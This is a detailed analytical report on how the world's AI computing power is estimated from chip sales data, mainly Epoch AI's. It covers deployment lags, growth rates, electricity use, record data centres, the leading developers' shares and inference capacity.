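Estimates of the industry's total computing power begin with the companies that sell AI chips, because nobody counts the chips as they start running. Epoch AI published the main public database of AI chip sales on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The first total was just over 15 million H100e, but the data for Nvidia and Google stopped in the autumn of 2025. By May, Epoch AI put the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. The number of chips sold also happens to be roughly 20 million, because the weaker and stronger chips average out to about one H100 each.

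### From revenue to H100-equivalents

For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI uses the revenue method described earlier. It divides each chip type's quarterly revenue by an average price to estimate the number of chips, then converts that number to H100e. It adds up the chip types to get the computing power added each quarter, and adds up the quarters since 2022 to get the stock.

For example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell chips in their first large quarter of sales, which at $37,000 each is about 297,000 chips. The quarter ended on 26 January 2025, so 71% of it fell in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that sales run at a constant rate within each financial quarter, which would put about 212,000 of the chips, or 537,000 H100e, in 2024. The database has slightly lower figures, 201,000 chips and 508,000 H100e, probably in part because Epoch AI first subtracts a few per cent of revenue for software and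 cloud services.

The constant rate is a simplification. Blackwell sales were rising steeply that winter, so January's share was probably larger than a constant rate implies. If only 60% of the chips were sold in 2024, the world's stock at the end of that year would be about 1% smaller.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the different methods needed for other vendors. The table shows the starting point for each estimate and each vendor's share of the computing power sold in the third quarter of 2025.

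| Vendor | Main evidence | Share of computing power sold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported revenue, estimated prices | 64% |
| Google | Revenue of its supplier Broadcom, estimated production costs | 21% |
| Amazon | Amazon's own count of Trainium2 chips | 6% |
| AMD | Partly disclosed revenue, estimated prices | 5% |
| Huawei | Outside analysts' estimates of chips shipped | 4% |

Google's figure takes the most steps to estimate. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in 2025. About 65% of that came from custom AI chips, and Google probably paid around $12 billion of it. To get a price per chip, Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit. A TPUv7 costs roughly $5,000 to make, so at a 60% profit margin it would sell for about $12,500. Epoch AI's central estimate is $12,000, but one research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean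 50% more chips for the same revenue. Google bought few TPUv7s before 2026, so the disagreement affects estimates for 2026 much more than those for 2025.

### Errors and omissions

Later evidence exposed one large error in the database. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, based on satellite images of Amazon's data centres and guesses about how many of the chips were elsewhere. In February 2026 Amazon reported 1.4 million. The original estimate was 1.8 times that figure, which shows that estimates made this way can be far off, but correcting it lowered the world total by only about 0.7 million H100e, or 4%.

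Estimates for Huawei vary even more. Epoch AI counts about 800,000 Huawei Ascend chips in 2025, or 530,000 H100e. The US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely in China. If that figure covered all of Huawei's chips, the world's stock would be only about 2% smaller.

The count of Nvidia chips matters far more. Replacing Epoch AI's figures with the ones Jensen Huang gave in October 2025 would add about 0.9 million H100e to the world total. Nearly all the extra chips are Blackwells that Nvidia sold in 2025, so the total's growth that year would rise from about 3.0× to 3.2×.

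The database leaves out several smaller groups of chips:

- **Other designers.** Meta, Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq make AI chips too. Epoch AI thinks they account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.
- **Amazon's newest chip.** Trainium3 went on general sale in December 2025, but too little information existed to estimate how many Amazon had received.
- **Older chips.** Nvidia's figures start in 2022, Google's in late 2022 and most others in 2024. This barely affects the total for 2025 but makes growth in earlier years look too fast.

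Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its total. The 2022 chips in its database total only 0.28 million H100e, so scrapping all of them would reduce the 2025 stock by 1.4%. Scrapping all the 2023 chips as well would reduce it by 8%, but most of those are probably still running.

The world total should include smuggled chips, because vendors record the sale before the chips are smuggled. But smuggling does affect estimates of where chips are. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Any chips smuggled into China would be missing from those records, making the estimate of China's share too low.

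### How many of the chips are running

If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, the chips running at the end of 2025 are those that vendors had sold by the end of September, which total about 16 million H100e. If they take two quarters, the total is about 12 million.

The best public evidence on the lag comes from CoreWeave, which reported in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it. By late 2025 this had fallen to "within weeks". The full lag is longer, though it isn't clear by how much, because these figures leave out the time before delivery. Nvidia often sells chips to companies that build servers, and it can record the revenue well before a cloud company receives the hardware.

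Amazon's chips suggest a short lag between receiving chips and running them. Epoch AI estimates that about 1.03 million Trainium2s were running at the Indiana and Mississippi sites at the end of 2025. Amazon had probably received about 750,000 by the end of June and a little over a million by the end of September, which is just enough to fill the two sites if the lag is one quarter, but too few if it is two. The evidence is limited because the count for Mississippi alone could be anywhere from 190,000 to 540,000, and because Amazon has an unusually direct route from chip supplier to data centre.

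The problems with Nvidia's GB200 racks in early 2025 would have lengthened the lag for a while, but they have little effect on the year-end figures. Blackwells made up less than 8% of the computing power sold by the end of 2024, and all of them were sold in the last quarter, so with a one-quarter lag, none of them count as running by then anyway. By the end of 2025, customers had had months to install the delayed racks. The delays probably pushed growth to later in 2025 without changing the year's total much.

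The lag also has some effect on growth:

| Lag from sale to operation | Running at end of 2024 (million H100e) | Running at end of 2025 (million H100e) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 20 | 3.0× |
| One quarter | 4.9 | 16 | 3.3× |
| Two quarters | 3.5 | 12 | 3.4× |

Growth is higher with a longer lag because the calculation uses an earlier period, when the stock was growing faster. "Roughly tripled" therefore describes the chips sold, and the chips in operation probably grew a little more than that.

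A change in the lag would affect growth in the operating stock much more than the lag's length would. If the average lag fell from a quarter and a half to one quarter during 2025, the operating stock grew about 3.8×. If it rose from one quarter to two, the stock grew only about 2.5×. CoreWeave's figures suggest that the lag fell, but CoreWeave is only one company, so the 3.8× is better treated as a possibility than as an estimate.

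### Growth in the stock and growth in additions

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for the industry, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Published rate | Period | What grew |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3× a year | Since 2019 | Stock of Nvidia chips only |
| 3.3× a year | 2022 to 2025 | Additions |
| About 3× | 2025 | Stock |
| 2.7× | 2025 compared with 2024 | Additions |
| About 6× a year | 2023 | Additions |
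| About 2.5× a year | Since 2024 | Additions |

Epoch AI calculated the 3.3× figure by fitting a trend to the computing power sold each quarter, with a 90% range of 2.7× to 4.1×. It describes the figure as growth in "total available computing capacity", which readers could mistake for growth in all the computing power accumulated so far.

That figure may also be too low, even as an estimate of how fast additions grow. Fitting the same kind of trend to only the complete quarters in Epoch AI's table gives about 3.9× a year. Including the incomplete quarters at either end lowers the result to about 3.4×, so Epoch AI probably included them. The data for the last quarter cover less than a month of Nvidia's sales, so sales falsely appear to collapse at the end of 2025.

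A single growth rate for 2022 to 2025 hides a sharp change. Quarterly additions rose from 0.09 million H100e at the end of 2022 to 0.53 million a year later, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. These additions have grown much more slowly since.

#### Why the two rates differ

In the earlier example, the stock's growth rate fell towards that of additions. To show why the two rates differed, this example starts before the surge in additions, which jump sixfold in the first year and then grow 2.5× a year.

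| Year | Additions | Growth in additions | Stock at end of year | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | | 1.0 | |
| 1 | 3.0 | 6× | 4.0 | 4.00× |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.5× | 11.5 | 2.88× |
| 3 | 18.8 | 2.5× | 30.3 | 2.63× |
| 4 | 46.9 | 2.5× | 77.1 | 2.55× |

During the surge, the total stock of computing power grows more slowly than annual additions because it still includes everything installed before. Afterwards, the stock grows faster than additions because one year's additions are very large compared with what is left from earlier years.

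If additions grow by a constant factor a, and the stock grew by a factor G this year, then next year

growth in stock = 1 + a × (1 − 1/G)

The stock's growth rate, G, stays constant only when it equals a, the growth rate of additions, so G settles at a. When a is 2.5, the gap between them shrinks by more than half each year.

The real figures follow the same pattern. The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, using Amazon's count of Trainium2 chips and the total of 20 million for the end of 2025.

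| Year | Additions (million H100e) | Growth in additions | Stock at end of year (million H100e) | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | | 0.28 | |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 4.6× | 1.6 | 5.6× |
| 2024 | 5.2 | 4.0× | 6.7 | 4.3× |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 2.6× | 20 | 3.0× |

The series greatly overstates the stock's growth in 2023, because it starts from zero in 2022 and leaves out every earlier chip. The growth figures for 2024 are also too high, because AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the database that year. These vendors accounted for about 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI's own table, although Epoch AI writes that they made up less than 10% of production in early 2024 and that the effect on growth is therefore probably minimal. If only Nvidia and Google are counted, additions grew 3.1× in 2024 and the stock grew 3.6×.

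The 2025 figures don't have this problem. They give a growth in additions of 2.6× instead of the published 2.7×, and rounding in the 20 million total could easily explain the difference.

Almost none of the growth in 2025 came from selling more chips. Nvidia sold about 1.07 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2024 and 1.03 million a year later, but their combined computing power rose from 0.83 million to 2.37 million H100e. Blackwells had replaced most of the Hoppers in Nvidia's sales, including many of the weak H20s for China. Switching to a new chip generation can nearly triple the computing power added each quarter without any increase in the number of chips sold, and growth may slow once the switch is complete.

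#### The latest figures

The 2.5× rate comes from an analysis Epoch AI published on 29 October 2026. Epoch AI found some signs that growth had slowed further since 2024, but they were not statistically significant. They could also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next chips, Rubin, by the end of July.

If additions keep growing 2.5× a year, the formula above gives growth in the stock of 2.7× in 2026 and just under 2.6× in 2027, down from 3.0× in 2025. On 18 November, Epoch AI published a figure of 2.6× for a year's growth in "compute capacity", alongside a higher one for the capacity to run AI agents. It is unclear from the headline whether the 2.6× refers to the stock or to additions, but by then the two growth rates should have been close enough for it to describe either.

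Growth can be uneven from quarter to quarter. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs to Google, for example, doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching about 2 million H100e. They had grown 2.5× from about 0.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, the same as the industry's trend.

Capital spending provides a rough check on these estimates. The largest cloud companies increased theirs by about 70% in 2025, and AI chips have historically provided about 30% more computing power per dollar each year. Together, these figures imply that additions of computing power grew about 2.2×, somewhat below the 2.7× estimated from chip sales. The gap is unsurprising because Blackwell improved computing power per dollar by more than the historical average, and capital spending also pays for buildings and for equipment unrelated to AI.

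### Electrical power

Chip sales can also show how much electricity the industry needs. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips of each type by the chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and electrical losses. It estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full power would take about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State.

The same method gives about 13 GW for the chips sold by the end of 2024. The industry's power capacity therefore grew about 2.3× in 2025, while its computing power grew 3.0×. Computing power per watt rose by about 30%, in line with the long-term trend.

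The multiplier of 2.5 comes from GB200 racks, and older servers have more overhead. The H100 in the earlier example needed about 2.9 times its rated power. Using 2.9 for hardware sold before 2025 and 2.5 for hardware sold later would raise the 2024 power estimate to about 15 GW and lower the growth to 2.1×. The estimate of the industry's growth in power is therefore uncertain, but power clearly grew more slowly than computing power.

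These figures include chips that were still waiting for installation. Assuming a one-quarter lag before chips are installed, those in operation needed about 10 GW of power at the end of 2024 and 26 GW at the end of 2025, 2.6 times as much.

Actual electricity use also depends on how hard the equipment runs. If operating capacity grew steadily from 10 to 26 GW during 2025, it averaged about 17 GW. At 60% to 70% of peak draw, AI data centres would have used roughly 90 to 100 terawatt-hours that year. This is only a rough estimate, because nobody has measured that percentage across the industry.

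### The largest single sites

A new record for the largest data centre gets more attention than a quarter's chip sales, and anyone with satellite images can check it. The record for computing power at a single site has grown about 3.3× a year, and the record for IT power about 2.3× a year. When Epoch AI simulated errors in the data, the growth rate for computing power ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year.

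Both rates are close to the industry's growth in 2025, but that is partly luck. The trend in computing power rests on only ten records:

| Date | Site | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | SpaceXAI, Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | SpaceXAI, Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
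| December 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | 760,000 |

The table has nine rows because the published list of past records has nine dated entries, although Epoch AI counts ten. Growth over a single year depends heavily on the starting date. From the end of December 2024 to the end of December 2025, the record rose 4.7×. From mid-February 2025 to mid-February 2026, it rose only 2.4×, because the February 2025 record already included the second half of Colossus 1.

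The size of the largest site can also stay flat while the industry grows. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents that summer, and no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. It expected two sites with about 3.5 million each to bring the record back to its trend at that point. If the computing power the industry adds each year keeps growing 2.5× a year, the world's total will more than double during that pause.

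New Carlisle's 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025 was about 3% of the computing power in operation worldwide. Even 13 of the largest American data centres together held only about 15% of the chips delivered by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's site database covered about 26% of global computing power in March 2026 and 44% in September. Much of that increase came from finding and adding more sites, so the growth of the database's total can't be used to measure the industry's growth.

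Record site sizes are also a poor measure of a single developer's computing power. Google held the record in August 2024 with 80,000 H100e at Papillion, Nebraska, and the site was still the same size in May 2026. Over 2025 alone, Google's operating chips grew about 3.6×, with the new ones spread over many other sites. OpenAI's campus in Abilene grew from nothing in June 2025 to about 250,000 H100e in December, but that was only about a seventh of the computing power OpenAI used.

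## Developers' growth compared with the industry's

Epoch AI's central estimates are that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5× in 2025 and the world's stock of operating AI chips grew about 3.3×, so OpenAI's growth factor was a little over a third larger than the industry's. The figures are comparable because both measure growth in stocks of operating chips, in H100e, over the same twelve months.

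OpenAI's growth of about 4× a year is not directly comparable with the 2.5× that Epoch AI gives for the industry since 2024. The 4× measures OpenAI's total computing power, while the 2.5× measures the chips sold each quarter. The periods also differ, because OpenAI's figures stop at the end of 2025 and the industry's run into 2026. Comparing the two rates anyway would suggest that OpenAI is growing 60% faster than the industry, which would double its share of the world's computing power in about 18 months. With the 2025 lead of 38%, doubling would take about 26 months.

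It is also fair to compare OpenAI's additions with the industry's, which shows how much of the new capacity OpenAI is getting. OpenAI added about 283,000 H100e in 2024 and 1.36 million in 2025. If chips take one quarter to install, the industry added about 3.9 million and 11.1 million in those years, so OpenAI's share of new capacity rose from 7% to 12%. OpenAI's 2024 figure is uncertain, though, because it comes from subtracting 0.2 GW from 0.6 GW. Rounding alone means that OpenAI could have added anything from 0.3 to 0.5 GW.

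Counting all chips sold, including those still in storage or transit, would lower the industry's growth to 3.0× and raise OpenAI's apparent lead to 50%. The industry total also includes OpenAI's own chips. Excluding them lowers the industry's growth only slightly, from 3.3× to 3.2×, because OpenAI had only about a tenth of the total.

### Computing power and electricity

The next table splits OpenAI's and the industry's growth in 2025 into power and efficiency. The lead is OpenAI's growth factor divided by the industry's, so a lead of 1 would mean equal growth.

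| | OpenAI | Industry | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 4.5× | 3.3× | 1.38 |
| Electrical power | 3.2× | 2.6× | 1.22 |
| Computing power per watt | 1.43× | 1.26× | 1.14 |

Epoch AI measures the industry's electricity as facility power, while OpenAI's gigawatts are probably IT power. This doesn't affect growth if the ratio of facility power to IT power (PUE) stayed the same, but it does affect shares. Dividing OpenAI's 1.9 GW by the industry's 26 GW gives 7%, which is too low. Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5 combines a factor of about 1.74 for servers and networking with one of about 1.43 for cooling and losses. Dividing the 26 GW by 1.43 gives 18 GW of IT power, so OpenAI's share was between 10% and 11%, about the same as its share in H100e.

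Most of OpenAI's lead comes from faster growth in electrical power. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips have the same mix as Nvidia's overall sales, so Blackwell's arrival raises efficiency for both OpenAI and the industry. OpenAI's faster growth also gives it a younger fleet. At the end of 2025, about 68% of its power went to chips less than a year old, compared with 62% for the industry. But if both had started with the same fleet and bought the same chips, that difference would have made OpenAI's fleet only about 3% more efficient.

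The efficiency gap in the table is larger, at 14%. Part of it may be real, because the industry total includes many chips that do less work per watt than a GB200, such as Amazon's Trainium2. Part probably comes from the multiplier of 2.5, which is too low for older servers. If the multiplier is 2.9 for hardware sold before 2025, the industry's electrical power grew only about 2.4×, OpenAI's lead in electrical power rises to 1.32, and the efficiency gap shrinks to about 5%. Depending on the multiplier, electrical power accounts for roughly 60% to 85% of the lead in computing power, on a logarithmic scale.

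### How much error the lead can absorb

Errors that affect both years equally cancel out, as they do in OpenAI's own growth factor. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that ranges for two companies can overlap even when one almost certainly has more, because both ranges include the same uncertainty about Nvidia's total. That shared uncertainty cancels less when OpenAI is compared with the world, because an error in the Nvidia data affects the two totals by different amounts. If Nvidia sold more Blackwells than Epoch AI thinks, the world total rises by the full number of extra chips. OpenAI's total barely changes, because the power it disclosed limits how many chips it could have been running.

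| Case for 2025 | OpenAI | Industry | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates, one-quarter deployment lag | 4.5× | 3.3× | 1.38 |
| Two-quarter lag in both years | 4.5× | 3.4× | 1.32 |
| Nvidia's own count of Blackwells is right | 4.6× | 3.4× | 1.33 |
| OpenAI had 0.65 GW at the end of 2024, not 0.6 | 4.1× | 3.3× | 1.27 |
| Only half of OpenAI's new power went to Blackwells | 4.2× | 3.3× | 1.28 |
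| The industry's lag fell from 1.5 quarters to one | 4.5× | 3.8× | 1.19 |
| 0.65 GW, half Blackwells and a falling lag together | 3.8× | 3.8× | 1.01 |
| OpenAI's growth estimated from cloud spending | 3.2× | 3.3× | 0.99 |

No single error in the power estimate would eliminate the lead, but three moderate errors in the same direction would. The true lead could just as easily be larger than estimated. For example, it would be 1.53 if OpenAI had 0.55 GW at the end of 2024.

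The cloud-spending estimate is the most serious challenge to the view that OpenAI outgrew the industry, because it would leave OpenAI's share of operating capacity at about 10% in both years. But the 506,000 H100e it implies for the end of 2024 is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's disclosed power. That many H100s would need about 735 MW, and Blackwells had barely gone on sale, so they couldn't have made up the difference. Even if OpenAI had 650 MW and used it all for Hoppers, it would have had only about 447,000 H100e. Growth from there to the spending estimate of 1.64 million at the end of 2025 would be 3.7×, a multiple about 12% higher than the industry's.

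OpenAI could fit more chips than that limit allows if it understated its capacity or if its servers needed less overhead than Epoch AI assumes. Still, a lead of 10% to 40% seems more likely than no lead.

The evidence for the other developers is mixed. Anthropic's growth, estimated from its spending at 3.8× to 5.1×, is above the industry's 3.3×, while SpaceXAI's 3.0× or 3.1× is slightly below it. The figures for Google DeepMind (3.8×) and Meta Superintelligence Labs (4.0×) are too uncertain to be strong evidence either way. The sum of the central estimates for all five developers grew from 1.47 million to 6.13 million H100e, or 4.2×, while the rest of the industry grew about 2.9×.

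### Why 2024 doesn't settle the question

OpenAI's computing power grew faster than the industry's in 2025 but not in 2024. Epoch AI's quarterly sales table implies that the industry was running about 1.04 million H100e at the end of 2023, again assuming a one-quarter lag after sale, and about 4.9 million a year later. The industry's total therefore grew 4.7× in 2024, compared with 3.7× for OpenAI.

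The 4.7× figure is too high because of gaps in the early data. Counting only Nvidia and Google lowers it to just under 4×, still slightly above OpenAI's growth. OpenAI outgrew the industry in 2024 only if the table omits more than about 0.36 million H100e that were already running at the end of 2023. That equals 1.1 million A100s, or about a year and a half of Nvidia's A100 sales at the 2022 rate. An omission that large is plausible because Nvidia had been shipping A100s since mid-2020, but nobody has counted the missing chips.

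The industry's rapid growth in 2024 was partly a delayed effect of the rush for H100s in 2023. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products rose from $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year (3.4× growth) and $102.3 billion the year after (2.6×), according to figures compiled by Epoch AI. OpenAI grew quickly in both years, but in 2024 an unusually large number of new chips went to other buyers.

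Epoch AI says the evidence is too thin for stable trendlines. Two yearly growth factors give almost no idea of how much OpenAI's growth normally varies, whereas Pilz and colleagues estimated their trend from 57 leading systems over six years. It is reasonable to say that OpenAI grew faster than the industry in 2025, but one year's difference doesn't show that OpenAI grows a third faster every year.

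### Shares of the world's computing power

A developer that grows faster than the industry gains share, and the size of its share depends heavily on the deployment lag. The table gives the shares at the end of 2024 and 2025. The combined share for all five developers is calculated by applying the same lag to the chips that Google and Meta own.

| Lag from sale to operation | OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | With Anthropic and SpaceXAI, 2024 | With Anthropic and SpaceXAI, 2025 | All five, 2024 | All five, 2025 |
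|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 9% | 12% | 18% | 26% | 36% |
| One quarter | 8% | 11% | 16% | 22% | 30% | 38% |
| Two quarters | 11% | 15% | 23% | 30% | 37% | 47% |

A longer lag raises OpenAI's share because it shrinks the world's operating stock without changing OpenAI's own capacity. The first row is a lower limit, since some chips are always waiting for installation. The other two rows match Epoch AI's published ranges for the end of 2025, which are roughly 10% to 15% for OpenAI and 20% to 30% for OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together.

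The lag has less effect on the five developers' combined share. If chips take longer to install, Google and Meta also have fewer running, so the estimates for their labs fall along with the world total. The five probably used less than half of the world's operating capacity. With a one-quarter lag, their share would be 48% even if DeepMind and Meta's lab were both at the top of their 90% ranges. With a two-quarter lag, the share would exceed half if the estimate for either lab were modestly too low.

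Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own machines. In May, Epoch AI thought that counting these machines could raise the developers' share by up to about five percentage points. Its September estimate for Anthropic already includes them, so the remaining adjustment is mainly for OpenAI.

Dean (2025) made separate estimates for the end of 2024 in *Compute Forecast*, which accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. To match Dean's world total, the Epoch AI column counts all chips sold, with no lag.

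| User of computing power, end of 2024 | Dean | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 6% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 3% |
| SpaceXAI | 2% | 3% |
| Google DeepMind | 6% | 9% |
| Meta's AI lab | 4% | 6% |
| Everyone else | 79% | 74% |

The percentages are close, but the quantities behind them differ more. Dean put OpenAI at 460,000 H100e and the world at 8.5 million, while Epoch AI's figures are 386,000 and 6.7 million. Combining Dean's 2024 figures with Epoch AI's for 2025 gives growth of 3.8× for OpenAI and 2.4× for the world, so OpenAI's growth is 1.6 times the world's. Dean's higher starting figures reduce both growth rates, but they reduce the world's more.

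Dean estimated OpenAI's total from reported costs, so that figure is also based on spending and can't settle the disagreement between the spending and power estimates. Dean and Epoch AI also differ on Anthropic's total, which Dean estimated at 360,000 H100e and Epoch AI at 209,000. Dean included a new cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips, equivalent to about 260,000 H100e. Many of those chips may not have been running yet, since Amazon's site in Indiana appears in Epoch AI's list of record data centres only from June 2025.

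### Who uses the rest

If 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, everyone other than the five developers was using almost 10 million of them. Ownership is more concentrated than use. According to Epoch AI, the five largest owners' share of computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, but they rent much of it out.

Some of the remainder belongs to the developers' own parent companies. Google ran about 1.8 million H100e beyond what DeepMind used, partly for search, advertising and other products, and partly for cloud customers, including Anthropic. Meta had about 0.8 million outside its AI lab, mostly for choosing which posts and advertisements to show users.

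Chinese companies probably account for another large part of the remainder. If China's share of operating chips matched its share of sales, about 10%, it had around 1.6 million H100e. Epoch AI has so far covered only American developers, so the remainder includes leading Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, which may be at or near the frontier. Dean estimated that Chinese users had 14% of the world's computing power at the end of 2024, including chips in Malaysia and Singapore, and that they devoted only a fifth of it to developing advanced general-purpose AI.

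That leaves at least 5.5 million H100e, more than a third of the world's operating capacity, with no clear owner among these groups. Microsoft and Amazon have AI labs of their own. Smaller companies train language models or run free ones that other developers have published. Other users work on images, video, robotics and biology. Dean assigned 23% of the world's computing power at the end of 2024 to other American users and 18% to the rest of the world outside China. But Dean reached these figures mostly by subtracting everyone else's estimated share from the total, so they provide little information about how those users divide it.

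### Objections to the comparison

OpenAI's small starting size may partly explain its fast growth. A company with 0.2 GW can triple its capacity by renting a few more buildings, while the industry as a whole can grow only by making more chips and building more data centres, so we shouldn't expect the same growth factor forever. But starting size doesn't fully explain 2025, when OpenAI took about 12% of all the capacity that came into operation. It also didn't determine growth among the five, since Anthropic grew considerably faster than SpaceXAI after the two had almost the same computing power at the end of 2024.

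Another objection is that developers can gain computing power by renting it from other companies, which speeds up their own growth without adding to the world's total. Colossus 1, which Anthropic began renting from SpaceXAI in May 2026, has about a quarter as much computing power as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. SpaceX has also agreed to rent about 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month, according to Epoch AI.

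The objection is right that the growth factor measures the computing power available to a developer and can't show whether that developer caused new data centres to be built. Adding up the five developers removes transfers among them, and their total still grew 4.2× in 2025. Some of that growth could have come from Google and Meta moving chips to their AI labs from other parts of the company. But if each lab's share of its parent's chips had stayed at the 2024 level, the five developers' total would still have grown 4.0×. The calculation can't rule out transfers from other cloud customers, such as a start-up whose contract ended and whose chips went to OpenAI.

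The hardest objection to answer is that Epoch AI produced almost all of these estimates, including both sides of the main comparison. Dean's forecast is only partly independent, because it uses Epoch AI's estimates of who owned the chips and its trend for chip efficiency. Dean also gave feedback on Epoch AI's May article. Even so, Dean made the forecast before most of 2025 had passed, and it was fairly accurate. Dean predicted a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of the year, and Epoch AI later estimated 20 million. Dean also predicted that computing power would grow 3.4× a year for the leading company and 2.25× for the world, a ratio of 1.5.

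Dean's electricity figures are less convincing. Dean puts the world's AI data centres at 15 GW in 2025, half of Epoch AI's estimate. That is about 830 watts per H100e, which is only enough to power the computing equipment in a fleet of only GB200s, with nothing left for cooling. Most of the world's chips at the time were less efficient than GB200s.

SemiAnalysis's estimate of the computing power of Meta's lab is closer to Epoch AI's for 2025 than for 2024. It assigns the lab about half of the computing power Meta added in 2025, but only a sliver of what Meta had the year before. If that sliver was the cluster of 100,000 H100s, Meta's lab would have ended 2025 with about 770,000 H100e instead of 996,000. The five developers' share would fall by about one percentage point, and their combined growth would rise to about 4.5×. For DeepMind, by contrast, SemiAnalysis's estimate suggests a larger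 lab than Epoch AI's central figure does.

Company figures also allow a rough check that doesn't rely on Epoch AI's chip counts. Nvidia's cumulative sales of AI computing products since early 2022 grew 2.2×, from about $120 billion in October 2024 to $263 billion a year later. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, Hopper chips and GB200s cost about the same per watt, so cumulative sales roughly track the electrical capacity of Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's capacity grew 3.2× in 2025. The check leaves out Google's chips, which were growing faster than Nvidia's sales, so it probably overstates how much faster OpenAI grew than the whole industry.

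## Effective compute and other units of comparison

H100e measures only how fast a chip can do 8-bit arithmetic, so two chips with the same H100e can differ greatly in how well they run a model (inference). For example, the think tank IFP points out that Nvidia's H100 and H200 use the same logic die (the part that does the arithmetic), so each counts as one H100e. But the H200 has more and faster memory, which makes it better at inference.

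### Why running a model takes more than arithmetic

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), chips handle a request in two stages. In prefill, they process all the input tokens together and cache the intermediate results. In decoding, they produce the answer one token at a time, and for each token they have to read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the user's cache from memory. Prefill is therefore mostly limited by how fast the chips can do arithmetic, and decoding by memory bandwidth, which is how fast they can read data from memory. SemiAnalysis also finds that bandwidth tends to limit decoding.

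Epoch AI works through an example with Kimi K2.6, a free model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 GB200s. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 GB. The rack can read 576 TB per second, so reading all the weights once takes 0.87 milliseconds. Each read serves all current users, so serving more users at once is more efficient. For requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, Epoch AI calculates that bandwidth limits the rack up to about 870 simultaneous users, and arithmetic limits it above that.

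Memory capacity matters too. In this example, 8,000 tokens of cache take up about 280 MB, so a user with 262,000 tokens would need about 9.2 GB. A GB200 rack would have room for about 1,400 such users and a GB300 rack for about 2,200, although both racks count as the same number of H100e.

The GB300 rack might not be able to serve them all at an acceptable speed, though. A full rack has to read its entire memory to give each user one more token. At the peak bandwidth of 576 TB per second, that takes 36 milliseconds, so each user would get about 28 tokens a second, below the 35 that Epoch AI treats as the minimum. Speculative decoding can help, because a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed when bandwidth is the limit.

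Lower precision saves memory and speeds up arithmetic. A 4-bit weight takes half as long to read as an 8-bit one, and Blackwell chips can also calculate directly in 4 bits, which Hopper chips can't. A GB200 does about twice as many operations per second in 4 bits as in 8, and a GB300 about three times as many.

Links between chips matter because the largest models don't fit in one chip's memory. Several chips each hold part of the model and exchange results for every token. Fast links connect all 72 chips in a GB200 or GB300 rack, while a standard H200 server connects only eight.

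### The Inference Performance Index

Li (2026) combined these features into Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The unit is one GB300, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026).

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how the index works. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once in agentic work, where a model carries out a long task in many steps. Each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. The score depends on arithmetic speed, support for low precision, memory size, bandwidth and the links between chips. A GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200, although it counts as only 2.53 H100e.

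In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to all the AI chips sold by the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Total capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6× over that year, with a 90% range of 4.2× to 5.1×, while total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×.

Most of the difference comes from Blackwell. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips provided 50% of the stock's 8-bit computing power but 73% of its inference capacity. Each H100e of Blackwell provided about 2.7 times as much inference capacity as an H100e of other chips.

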